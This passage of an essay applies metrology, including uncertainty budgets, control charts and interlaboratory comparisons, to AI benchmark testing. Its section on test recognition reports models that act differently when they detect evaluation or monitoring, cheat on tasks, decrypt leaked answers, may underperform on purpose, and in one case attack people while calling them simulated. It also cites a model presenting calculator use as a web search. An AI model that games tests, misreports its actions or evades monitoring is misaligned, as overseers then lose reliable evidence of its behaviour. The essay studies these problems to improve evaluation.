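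Some inputs are also choices rather than random draws. The 1.5 points for the prompt format apply when an evaluator picks a reasonable format without knowing how it will affect the score. A developer might instead try 20 formats and publish the best score. On average, the best of 20 random draws is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so if the measurand is the average over reasonable formats, the published score would be about 2.8 points too high. An evaluator who knows about the search can handle this within the GUM approach by subtracting 2.8 points or redefining the measurand as the best of 20 formats. If the developer doesn't mention the search, the evaluator has no reason to do either.

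Critics can also say that the range of 0 to 6 points for leaks is a guess, and that putting it into a formula makes it look like a measurement. Metrologists reply that Type B evaluations openly express a degree of belief, and that leaving out the row amounts to claiming that leaks had no effect, which is a worse guess. This seems right to me as long as the evaluators show how much the guess affects the result.

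If they assume that values near 3 points are more likely than those at the ends of the range, the total uncertainty hardly changes, from ±8.4 to ±8.0. If leaks could have raised the score by as much as 12 points, the result would be 61% ± 10.

Writing a result as "63.7% ± 8.4" also makes it look too precise, as though the uncertainty were known to a tenth of a point, so it's better to round it to 64% ± 8. JCGM advises against calling such a range a confidence interval, which has a narrower meaning in statistics, and describes the evaluation of uncertainty as "neither a routine task nor a purely mathematical one". Evaluators should publish the whole budget so that others can replace a doubtful row. For example, someone who later finds that the model never saw any of the questions could delete the row for leaks and its correction, which would give 67% ± 8.

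## Checking that a calibrated test stays valid over time

An uncertainty budget describes a test as it was when somebody drew up the budget. A scale's sensor wears, so a scale that was accurate in January may read 3 g too high by June, and the shopkeeper can't tell from the display. An AI test can also change unnoticed, for example when somebody updates its software, when graders become stricter, or when the questions appear online.

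### Check standards and control charts

The simplest precaution is to recalibrate at regular intervals, which laboratories choose based on how fast the instrument has drifted. If a weight gains about 0.01 g a year and its error may not exceed 0.05 g, its owner can wait two years between calibrations but not ten. But an instrument can break the day after its calibration, and an error can last a long time when nobody makes the right comparison, as happened with BIPM's worn cylinders.

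Alongside their ordinary work, laboratories measure a *check standard*, a stable object, such as a spare 1 kg weight, that should give the same result every time. They plot the results on a *control chart*. NIST's *SOP 17* (2019), a procedure for calibration laboratories, sets warning limits at two standard deviations from the average of past results and control limits at three. If the results stay inside the limits, the process is "in control". This means only that it is consistent with the laboratory's past results, so a scale that has been 3 g off since its first day can still be in control. The chart is also most informative about loads similar to the check standard, so a 1 kg check weight is little help in judging a scale at 10 kg.

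A calibration is valid only within a stated working range and under stated conditions. A shop scale has a maximum load, a minimum load (below which rounding to the nearest gram causes too large a relative error) and a temperature range. JCGM's vocabulary calls the scale's temperature an *influence quantity* because it affects the reading but not the mass of the object being weighed. Evaluators could state the range of scores within which an AI test can tell models apart, along with the permitted software versions, time limits and prompts.

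### A monthly check with a fixed model

Suppose evaluators run a 500-question test once a month on an open-weight model whose files they have stored. Over the first year, its average score is 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The warning limits are then 57.6% and 62.4%, and the control limits are 56.4% and 63.6%. The second year begins like this:

| Month | Score of the fixed model | Position on the chart |
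|---|---|---|
| January | 60.6% | Within the limits |
| February | 58.8% | Within the limits |
| March | 61.2% | Within the limits |
| April | 57.2% | Below the warning limit |
| May | 55.8% | Below the control limit |

The model's weights are the same as before, so the evaluators look for a change in the test. They find that a software update in late March has been cutting off long answers. They undo the update and repeat every test they have run since it was installed. A model that writes longer answers than the check model will have lost more points, so they can't correct the affected scores by adding the same three or four points to each. If the check model were on a developer's servers, the evaluators would also have to consider whether the developer had changed it.

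When nothing has changed, about one result in 22 still falls outside the warning limits, and one in 370 falls outside the control limits. Small shifts are hard to detect. If an update lowers the model's scores by 2.4 points, each monthly run has a 16% chance of falling below the lower control limit, so the evaluators would need about six months on average to detect the change. The average of four runs a month varies half as much as a single run, which raises the chance of detecting the shift in the first month to 84%. NIST's *Control chart for bias and long-term variability*, an example from electrical measurement, also plots averages, each of six repetitions.

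### Judges who became harder to please

Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, has in effect run such a check on human judges. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" before seeing the models' names. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. They counted a model as unchanged if its weights were public or its developer offered it as a dated, fixed version, and left out 23 product names whose underlying model could change.

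They then compared votes on the same pair of models over time, so differences in quality between pairs couldn't affect the trend.

| Measure | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "Both are bad", whole period | +1.71 |
| "Both are bad", 2024 only | +1.91 |
| Stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner, 2024 only | 0.00 |
| "Both are bad", same voter over at least a month | +1.90 |
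| "Both are bad", same voter judging the same pair again | +2.30 |
| "Both are bad", first recorded votes, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". Fourteen pairs of models received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share of these votes rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they still chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. This proportion was less steady in 2023, when there were far fewer votes. Regular visitors became stricter, and people who first voted in 2024 were stricter from the start than those who had arrived in 2023.

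The site's overall figures don't show this change. Across all models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of the votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Yet an average model from the end of the period would be expected to score about 78% against an average model from the beginning. The models had improved a lot, but voters' standards had risen about as fast.

Because the drift affected nearly all models alike, Chen and colleagues could largely remove it. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they used votes on pairs without that model to estimate how much stricter voting had become by each month, then subtracted that amount. If "both are bad" votes on one model's pairs rose from 15% to 25% while those on other pairs rose by 9 points, the corrected figure would be 16%. The correction cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, but four of the 18 models still had a clear upward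 or downward trend.

The arrival of better models can't have directly caused the trend, since the pairs stayed the same, and a change in who votes can't explain why the same voters became stricter. The design can't fully rule out changes in the prompts, because the fixed models answered new prompts every month and the log doesn't contain the prompts' text. But the log does have labels for language, code, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty. Adjusting for these and for conversation length lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, and the trend is still 1.30 points on easy English prompts.

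By one common calculation, unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. But this figure depends on how much of the variation in votes a complete description of the prompts could explain. The recorded features explain about 2% of that variation. If a complete description could explain 10%, the unrecorded features would have to matter only 2.7 times as much as the recorded ones.

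Developers may also have served the same weights with new hidden instructions. Only 8 of 40 models passed a strict test for stable answer length, though the trend among those 8 was still 1.16 points. The votes can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws.

The success of the correction doesn't establish what caused the drift either. Harder prompts would have affected all the models at once, so the subtraction would have removed their effect too. Evaluators who only want comparable scores don't need to know the cause.

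An expert panel that calibrates an automated grader may drift in the same way. If the panel marked its first answers in March, the evaluators could mix 50 of them into next year's batch without telling the panel. Chen and colleagues expect fixed pairs of prompts and answers to be a stricter anchor than fixed models, since the prompts can't change. They also warn against removing all drift. If people's needs have grown, a lower rating correctly measures their satisfaction today, so a platform should report both the raw and the corrected figure.

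### Questions that leak

A control chart that tracks a fixed check model can miss leaked questions completely. If the model was trained before the benchmark was published, its score stays at, say, 60% however widely the questions circulate. Newer models may have trained on the questions, which would raise their scores without changing the chart. Evaluators therefore need to revise the allowance for leaks in the uncertainty budget regularly for as long as the questions are public.

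Leaks can also happen during the test. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and its answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can find them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A check model would help reveal these leaks if it also had web access, because its score would rise as more answers appeared online.

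A model can also pass a test without having the ability being tested, by exploiting a flaw in the task. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A final score doesn't distinguish such a pass from a real one, so evaluators have to look at what the model did during the task.

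### Scores at the ceiling

A shop scale shows an error when a load is too heavy, but a benchmark that is too easy for a model shows 100%, which looks like a valid result. On SvelteBench, which tests programming with a tool for building websites, 31 of 246 listed models share first place with 100%. The next-best models scored 98.9%, equivalent to about one failure in 90 attempts.

A test starts to measure a model's ability less well long before the model scores 100%. The table assumes the Rasch model and 500 equally difficult questions. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

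| Score | Wrong answers | Standard uncertainty of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 0.09 units |
| 90% | 50 | 0.15 units |
| 98% | 10 | 0.32 units |
| 99.8% | 1 | about 1 unit |

When a model scores 98%, a few mistakes in the answer key could account for most of the answers marked wrong. Evaluators could state a working range, perhaps from 5% to 95%, and report any score above it as a lower bound on ability. The check model also needs a score well inside the range, because if it already gets everything right, its score can't rise when the test becomes easier.

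### When the object recognises the test

A piece of cheese has the same mass whether or not it is on a scale. Weighing does affect it slightly, since the pan pushes up on it and may warm it, but people can estimate these effects from physics, and they are the same whether an inspector or a customer does the weighing. An AI model's behaviour, however, depends on the text it receives, and a test consists largely of such text. If the model has learned what tests look like, the test can change the behaviour that evaluators want to measure. This is worse than an ordinary influence quantity, which changes only the reading.

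Engineers have already had to deal with products that behave differently when tested. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected laboratory emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory results could have been misleading even if the instruments were perfectly calibrated.

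Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real conversations. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Tests were often recognisable from their format alone, for example when they looked like exam questions. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

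This ability alone doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in tests. The system card, or published safety report, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 provides stronger evidence. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during an automated audit and concluded that in 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the card includes little or no information about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

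A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task with a tempting shortcut, which Claude Fable 5.2 took in 34% of attempts. When the experimenter added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed (57% without the line and 53% with it). The experiment took a few days and covered a single task, and the post calls the finding very tentative.

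Evaluators can't correct for test recognition by always lowering a model's score, because recognising a test doesn't always raise it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them worse.

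Evaluators may also find it harder to see when a model has recognised a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

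Calibration is still useful in this situation, but for a narrower measurand, behaviour under test conditions. Evaluators can get a valid result for it by checking the grader, rerunning a fixed model and stating an uncertainty. They can't learn from these steps how that behaviour relates to behaviour in use. In the Fable experiment, a thousand more attempts with the added line would have given a more precise value near 7%, but that value would still have been a poor guide to the 34% without the line.

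A clock laboratory corrects for a disturbance by varying its strength and extrapolating to zero disturbance. Evaluators could similarly remove the clues that a model is being tested, one by one, and see at what point the results stop changing. But they would need to know when the model could no longer distinguish the test from real use, and *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that checking any measure of this requires data from real use.

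Some results depend less on whether the model recognised the test. A model that solves a hard problem without cheating has the ability to do so, even if it knew it was being tested. A failure is weaker evidence because models might underperform on purpose, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns. In safety tests, bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), examined an incident in which a model tried to attack real people during a test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, but it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

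### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions private protects against leaks as long as nobody outside sees them, but testing a hosted model means sending them to its developer's servers. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test for which the company Specific Labs licensed unpublished code from other companies. The best of eight set-ups solved 38.8% of the tasks. But there are only ten tasks, and each set-up attempted each one eight times on average. If two thirds of the variance lies between tasks, as in the earlier 500-question example, the score has an expanded uncertainty of about 26 percentage points as an estimate for similar work in general. Outsiders can't check the answer key or repeat the test, so the scores are comparable only with others from Specific Labs.

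Regularly replacing the questions helps against both leaks and the ceiling, but evaluators then have to connect each new version to the last. Examination boards do this by keeping some old questions in the new version. Suppose model A scored 70% on last year's test, including 70% on the 100 questions that evaluators keep. This year, model B scores 80% on the kept questions and 70% on the new ones, so the new questions are evidently harder. Under the Rasch model, A would have scored about 58% on them, so B is better even though both models have a headline score of 70%.

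With only 100 shared questions, the standard uncertainty of that 58% is more than 8 points. Keeping more questions would reduce it, but the kept questions have had the most time to leak. If B has trained on them and would otherwise have scored 70%, the new questions are no harder than the old ones, and B's lead is false. Evaluators can guard against this by running several old open-weight models on both versions, provided these models don't score close to zero on the new one. Errors also add up over time. If each yearly renewal contributes an independent uncertainty of 2 points, a comparison across nine renewals has an uncertainty of 6 points (√9 × 2).

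Neither remedy prevents a model from recognising a test. Comparing test results with behaviour in use addresses this directly. European regulators did this for cars after the Volkswagen affair, when they added road tests with portable instruments. Williams and colleagues use a similar method for models. Before a new model's release, they take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and let the new model write the next reply. A grader counts various kinds of bad behaviour in these replies to forecast how often they will occur in use. After the release, they check the forecast by applying the same grader to real conversations with the new model. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to its rate for real ones.

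When the rate of a bad behaviour changed by at least half after a release, the forecast direction was correct in 84% of cases. The forecasts were less reliable for exact rates, and for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2. The forecasts are likely to miss very rare failures, because a sample of a million conversations will probably not include something that happens once in ten million.

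Rates from real use are also hard to compare because they depend on what people ask, which differs between companies and changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for many kinds of behaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. As OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't get the data, because users' conversations are private.

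A fixed public collection of conversations would let everyone test every model on the same material. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Because WildChat is public, developers can also train their models on it.

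## Comparing results between laboratories

A control chart can show that a test gives the same results as last year, but not that last year's results were right. A laboratory is more likely to notice a long-standing error when somebody else tests the same model and gets a different score. Metrologists arrange such *interlaboratory comparisons*. National institutes compare their best standards with each other, and ordinary laboratories take tests that an outside organiser scores.

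### Key comparisons between national institutes

In October 1999, CIPM adopted a mutual recognition arrangement (MRA), under which national metrology institutes demonstrate that their standards and calibration certificates are equivalent (OECD, *BIPM review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*). They do this through *key comparisons*, which test the main techniques in each field of measurement. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the rules.

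One institute, the pilot, writes a protocol and arranges for a *transfer standard*, such as a steel weight, to circulate among the participants. They don't have to work under identical conditions, because the purpose is to compare what each can do with its own equipment. Each reports a value with a full uncertainty budget, and values without one don't go into the draft report.

If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the institute to check for numerical errors, but doesn't reveal how large the anomaly is or whether the result is too high or too low. An institute that knew it was 40 µg too high might look only for mistakes that would lower its result, and stop once they added up to 40 µg. If the check finds nothing, the result stands. The institute can't withdraw it for disagreeing with the others unless something outside the laboratory caused the disagreement, such as a transfer standard that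 drifted.

The pilot then combines the results into a *key comparison reference value*. An institute's *degree of equivalence* is its deviation from this value, together with the expanded uncertainty of that deviation. If the uncertainty is 20 µg, a deviation of 15 µg is consistent with the reference value, but one of 30 µg is not. BIPM's *CCM KC Report Template* recommends a graph with the reference value as the horizontal axis. An error bar that touches the axis is a good sign that the institute meets its uncertainty claims.

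BIPM publishes the results in a database. If they contradict the capabilities an institute has listed there, its regional organisation has 90 days to present a plan to correct the problem. If the plan does not solve the problem within six months of its detection, the organisation must ask BIPM to grey out the listing.

Institutes that can't join the worldwide comparison can take part in a regional one. BIPM links the two comparisons through institutes that participate in both, preferably at least two. If a linking institute measured 10 µg above the worldwide reference value, and a regional participant measured 5 µg above the linking institute, the participant is 15 µg above the reference value. The uncertainty of the link adds to the participant's own.

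### Proficiency tests for ordinary laboratories

Laboratories that test drinking water or patients' blood usually take *proficiency tests* instead. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets the requirements for organisers, and ISO 13528 describes the statistics. The organiser sends every laboratory a sample from the same batch and compares each result x with an *assigned value* X. Sometimes the organiser knows X because it added a measured amount of a substance to the sample. Otherwise X may come from a reference laboratory, a group of expert laboratories, or an average of the participants' results, calculated so that outliers hardly affect it.

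The most common score is the z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. Suppose the assigned value for lead in a water sample is 50 µg per litre and σ is 5 µg. A laboratory that reports 62 µg gets a z-score of 2.4. Scores between −2 and 2 are acceptable, scores beyond that are a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction means the laboratory should find out what went wrong.

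The z-score ignores the uncertainty that the laboratory stated. A second score, Eₙ, takes it into account:

Eₙ = (x − X) / √(U²lab + U²ref)

U_lab and U_ref are the expanded uncertainties of the laboratory's result and the assigned value. If Eₙ is between −1 and 1, the two values agree within their uncertainties. If Eₙ is outside that range, at least one of the values or uncertainties is probably wrong.

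### Two laboratories and one AI model

Suppose two laboratories run the same open-weight model on the same 200 questions and get 71% and 62%, and each has built an uncertainty budget. Neither laboratory is a recognised reference, but either result can serve as the reference value X, because swapping them only changes the sign of Eₙ.

| Expanded uncertainties | Combined | Eₙ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
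| 5 and 4 points | 6.4 points | 1.4 | They disagree |
| 8 and 7 points | 10.6 points | 0.85 | They agree |

The uncertainty budgets should include random variation between runs and anything the two laboratories may have done differently, such as their choice of grader or time limit. They should leave out the choice of questions, which is usually the largest entry in an AI test's budget. Both laboratories used the same questions, so that choice can't explain the nine-point gap between their scores.

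Including the uncertainty from the choice of questions would hide a real disagreement. If the variance between questions is 0.14, as in the earlier 500-question example, the choice of 200 questions adds an expanded uncertainty of 5.3 points. This raises the laboratories' uncertainties from 5 and 4 points to 7.3 and 6.6, and Eₙ falls from 1.4 to 0.91. A buyer who wants to know how the model would do on other questions still needs the wider range. Likewise, if both laboratories use the same grader and it makes the same errors on both sets of answers, the grader's uncertainty doesn't belong in the comparison.

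The second row of the table shows a weakness of Eₙ. The laboratories are still nine points apart, and they agree only because their stated uncertainties are larger. A laboratory that stated ±30 points would agree with almost everybody. Requiring a full uncertainty budget helps, because other participants can challenge an inflated entry. Z-scores are a further safeguard, because they ignore the laboratory's stated uncertainty. If an organiser accepts 71% as the assigned value and sets σ at 3 points, the second laboratory gets a z-score of −3 however wide its stated uncertainty is. Organisers could also set a maximum uncertainty in advance. If a safety decision depends on whether a model scores 60% or 70%, a result of ±8 points is of little use even when it agrees with the other laboratories' results.

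### What government AI institutes found when they tested together

In AI evaluation, the closest thing to a key comparison is a series of joint tests by a network of government bodies. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

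For the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall.

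| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1, %) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

All three institutes had given the model eight worked examples for GSM8K and let it reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same examples. Yet their first results differed by up to 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on output length. Correcting this raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points.

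The British and American results still differ by 1.6 points. The network doesn't define its "±", but the values match one standard error, calculated with the usual formula for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. Doubling them to get expanded uncertainties gives an Eₙ of about 1.0, which is at the limit. That formula includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, which was the same for both institutes, so a proper Eₙ would be higher. Singapore stated no uncertainty, so under BIPM's rules its result would not have appeared in the draft report.

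The 9.4-point gap on SQuAD2.0 was intentional. The American institute spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark because the institutes wanted to see how much the prompt mattered. Its score is closer to a best-effort measurement, while the other two are closer to what default settings produce, so the three results don't contradict each other.

The second exercise mainly compared graders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin, with the same settings in a slightly different computing environment. Staff at the participating institutes then judged the answers in their own languages and compared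 their verdicts with an AI grader's. The verdicts differed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but in no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. Often the model had given a warning followed by harmful advice, and the AI grader had accepted the answer because of the warning.

These rates are hard to compare between languages because different people marked the answers in each language. The AI grader may be worse at Japanese, or the Japanese annotators may have been stricter. The right verdict can also depend on the country. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian institute, which judged the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada.

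The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of the tasks, and another on 23% to 41%. The annotators also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some forced unclear cases into "pass" or "fail", while others readily marked them "not applicable". Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) later ran a joint test on data leaks, partly to examine such disagreements.

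In another part of the third exercise, the British, European and Australian institutes tested two open models on hacking tasks from the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks. They agreed on a baseline (a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens), and then each varied different settings. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference. A higher temperature lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's, probably because another setting restricted the second model to the 64 most likely next tokens. Two laboratories that both report "temperature 1.0" may therefore have tested under different conditions. Because the institutes divided up the variations, the exercise shows which settings matter but not whether the institutes' results agree.

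BIPM has a category for exercises like these, the *pilot study*, which laboratories use to explore a new field or to train. It doesn't normally accept a pilot study alone as evidence of what a laboratory can do. The network likewise says that its aim was to learn about methods. In the first exercise, the institutes had to look at each other's results and code to find out why their results differed, which suited that aim. But a team that sees its own 89.9% next to 94.8% and 96.4% knows to look for mistakes that lowered its result, and may stop looking when the numbers match. The later agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if the institutes had reached it independently.

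### One benchmark in several programs

Evaluators have known since at least 2023 that the software used to run a benchmark can change the score. That year, Hugging Face, which runs a popular leaderboard, investigated why its results for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, differed from published ones. The model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% with one program and 48.8% with another.

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nominally identical settings in widely used evaluation packages. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages measured different things under the same name. On TruthfulQA, one package calculates the probability the model assigns to the full text of each answer, while another looks only at the probabilities of the letters A to D. With the first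 method, a long correct answer can score lower than a short wrong one because every extra word lowers the answer's probability.

Even within one package, Li and colleagues could reverse the order of at least two models on each of five benchmarks by changing settings such as the prompt, the number of examples and the scoring method. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings of three models occurred. The models were fairly small and ran in compressed form, so the effect may be smaller for the strongest models.

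Results can also differ because of the rules for interpreting an answer. *Rollout Cards* (2026) compares the code of several evaluation packages. If a model hedges between two options on the science test GPQA, one package would probably count the answer as correct and two others as wrong. The first ignores the model's text and uses only the probabilities of the listed answers. None of the packages reports how often such answers occur.

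Comparing individual answers can reveal problems that an average hides. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a rerun of 14 benchmarks from HELM, an evaluation package whose developers publish their results. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun selected different questions, although both followed the same recipe. On another, the official records of the Pythia models contained only empty answers, which scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own results on 14 benchmarks with HELM's and excludes four because the two sources ranked the three shared models differently.

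When two laboratories disagree, they can find the stage responsible by exchanging stored answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, distinguishes between *re-scoring*, which applies new rules to the same answers, and *re-generation*, which has the model answer again. In the earlier example, suppose the first laboratory uses its own grader to mark the answers that scored 62% at the second. If the score rises to 69%, seven of the nine points of difference come from the grading. The other two come from how the laboratories ran the model, or from luck.

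Sometimes a laboratory can't reproduce its own score. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one setup on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 95 agent tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent behaved differently from run to run, and the AI grader wrote new marking criteria each time. If two laboratories each ran this test once, their scores would have to differ by more than 15 points for Eₙ to exceed 1 (√2 × 2 × 5.4 ≈ 15.3). If each laboratory averaged ten runs, a difference of five points would be enough.

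### The network's best-practice document

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance for outside evaluators who test language models with automated grading. *Best Practice* treats the comparability of grading separately from that of answer generation. Grading should always use the same criteria and the same graders, because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect how the evaluators judged the answers. The way the models generate their answers can vary with the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators should keep the prompt and settings the same to find out whether a particular prompt works better for one model than for another, but they may need to tailor the prompt to each model to find out what it is capable of.

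This distinction is sensible and would have helped explain the three SQuAD2.0 results. But when two laboratories each look for the best prompt, the comparison also reflects their skill at writing prompts.

The network also advises evaluators to divide a benchmark's questions into separate sets. They use a handful for exploration, typically 70% to 80% for improving prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. This prevents them from tuning a prompt to the questions they report on. But scores are harder to compare if each laboratory makes its own random split. With 500 questions, each might report on a different set of 125, and the choice of questions would add almost 6 points of expanded uncertainty to each score. The laboratories can avoid this by agreeing on the split beforehand.

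Evaluators should also record the exact model version, provider, code and settings, and check early results against scores from the developer or other published tests. The network tells them to investigate "substantial discrepancies", but gives no criterion, such as Eₙ, for deciding which are substantial.

The guidance covers mainly tests of capability that already exist. It leaves out:

- how to build a new evaluation and how to interpret the results
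- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of agents, although many of the practices apply to them too
- assessments that need expert judgement
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- studies of how much a model helps people with a task
- open-world evaluations, a newer approach

The joint exercises had the most trouble in several of these areas. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

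### Consensus and shared errors

If nobody knows the true score, an organiser can use the participants' results to calculate a consensus value. Suppose five laboratories test the same model and get 70%, 71%, 71%, 72% and 62%. The average is 69.2%, and the median, which the one low result hardly affects, is 71%. Compared with the median, the fifth laboratory's result looks nine points too low.

But perhaps the first four laboratories use the same package, which accepts any answer that mentions the correct option somewhere, and the fifth wrote its own, stricter program. The fifth result may then be the only correct one. The five laboratories provide closer to two independent checks for software errors than five. If each of the four has an independent standard uncertainty of 2 points, and their shared software contributes a common standard uncertainty of 4 points, their average has an uncertainty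 of 4.1 points (√(2²/4 + 4²)). Someone who treated all the errors as independent would calculate only 2.2 points.

BIPM considers a key comparison reference value a close approximation of the true value. This is plausible for the kilogram because the institutes use methods as different as Kibble balances and silicon spheres, which are unlikely to share an error. AI laboratories, however, often use the same packages, questions and graders. Following the network's advice on grading makes their scores easier to compare, but if the shared grader is too lenient, all the scores will be too high by similar amounts.

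The hacking tests contained several errors of this kind. Seah and colleagues found that the instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt", but the real file was "encrypt.py". This directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a download that didn't work inside the test environment, and both models failed it every time. Laboratories that used the same copy of these tasks would get similarly low scores, so even a perfect Eₙ would not reveal the errors.

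To test grading, organisers of AI comparisons could prepare a sample with a known value, as in the water tests. They might collect 500 stored answers to programming tasks, 350 of them correct and 150 with a deliberately added bug, and ask each laboratory what share is correct. The assigned value is 70%. If σ is 2 points, a laboratory that reports 64% gets a z-score of −3, even if every other laboratory also reports 64%. The added bugs would have to resemble the mistakes AI models make, or the sample would have the same problem as a blood-test material that isn't commutable.

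Organisers can't do the same for the stage at which a model generates its answers, because nobody can build a model with a known ability. They could instead have two teams write test software from the same description, without seeing each other's code, and run it on the same stored model. If the scores agree, a programming mistake is unlikely to explain them, though both teams may have copied a mistake in the description, such as the name of a file that doesn't exist.

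## What metrology institutes and standards bodies have done so far

Before laboratories can test their graders on 500 stored answers, someone has to prepare the answers, certify what share of them are correct, and send every laboratory the same set. National metrology institutes and WHO do this kind of work for weights and blood tests. Metrologists in several countries now want to do it for AI, but so far they have mostly produced plans, committees and advice.

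The progress of each attempt can be judged by whether it specifies a measurand, supplies a reference with an assigned value, offers a calibration service so that other laboratories can link their own tests to the reference, and requires a stated uncertainty. All four are in place for an inspector's 1 kg weight.

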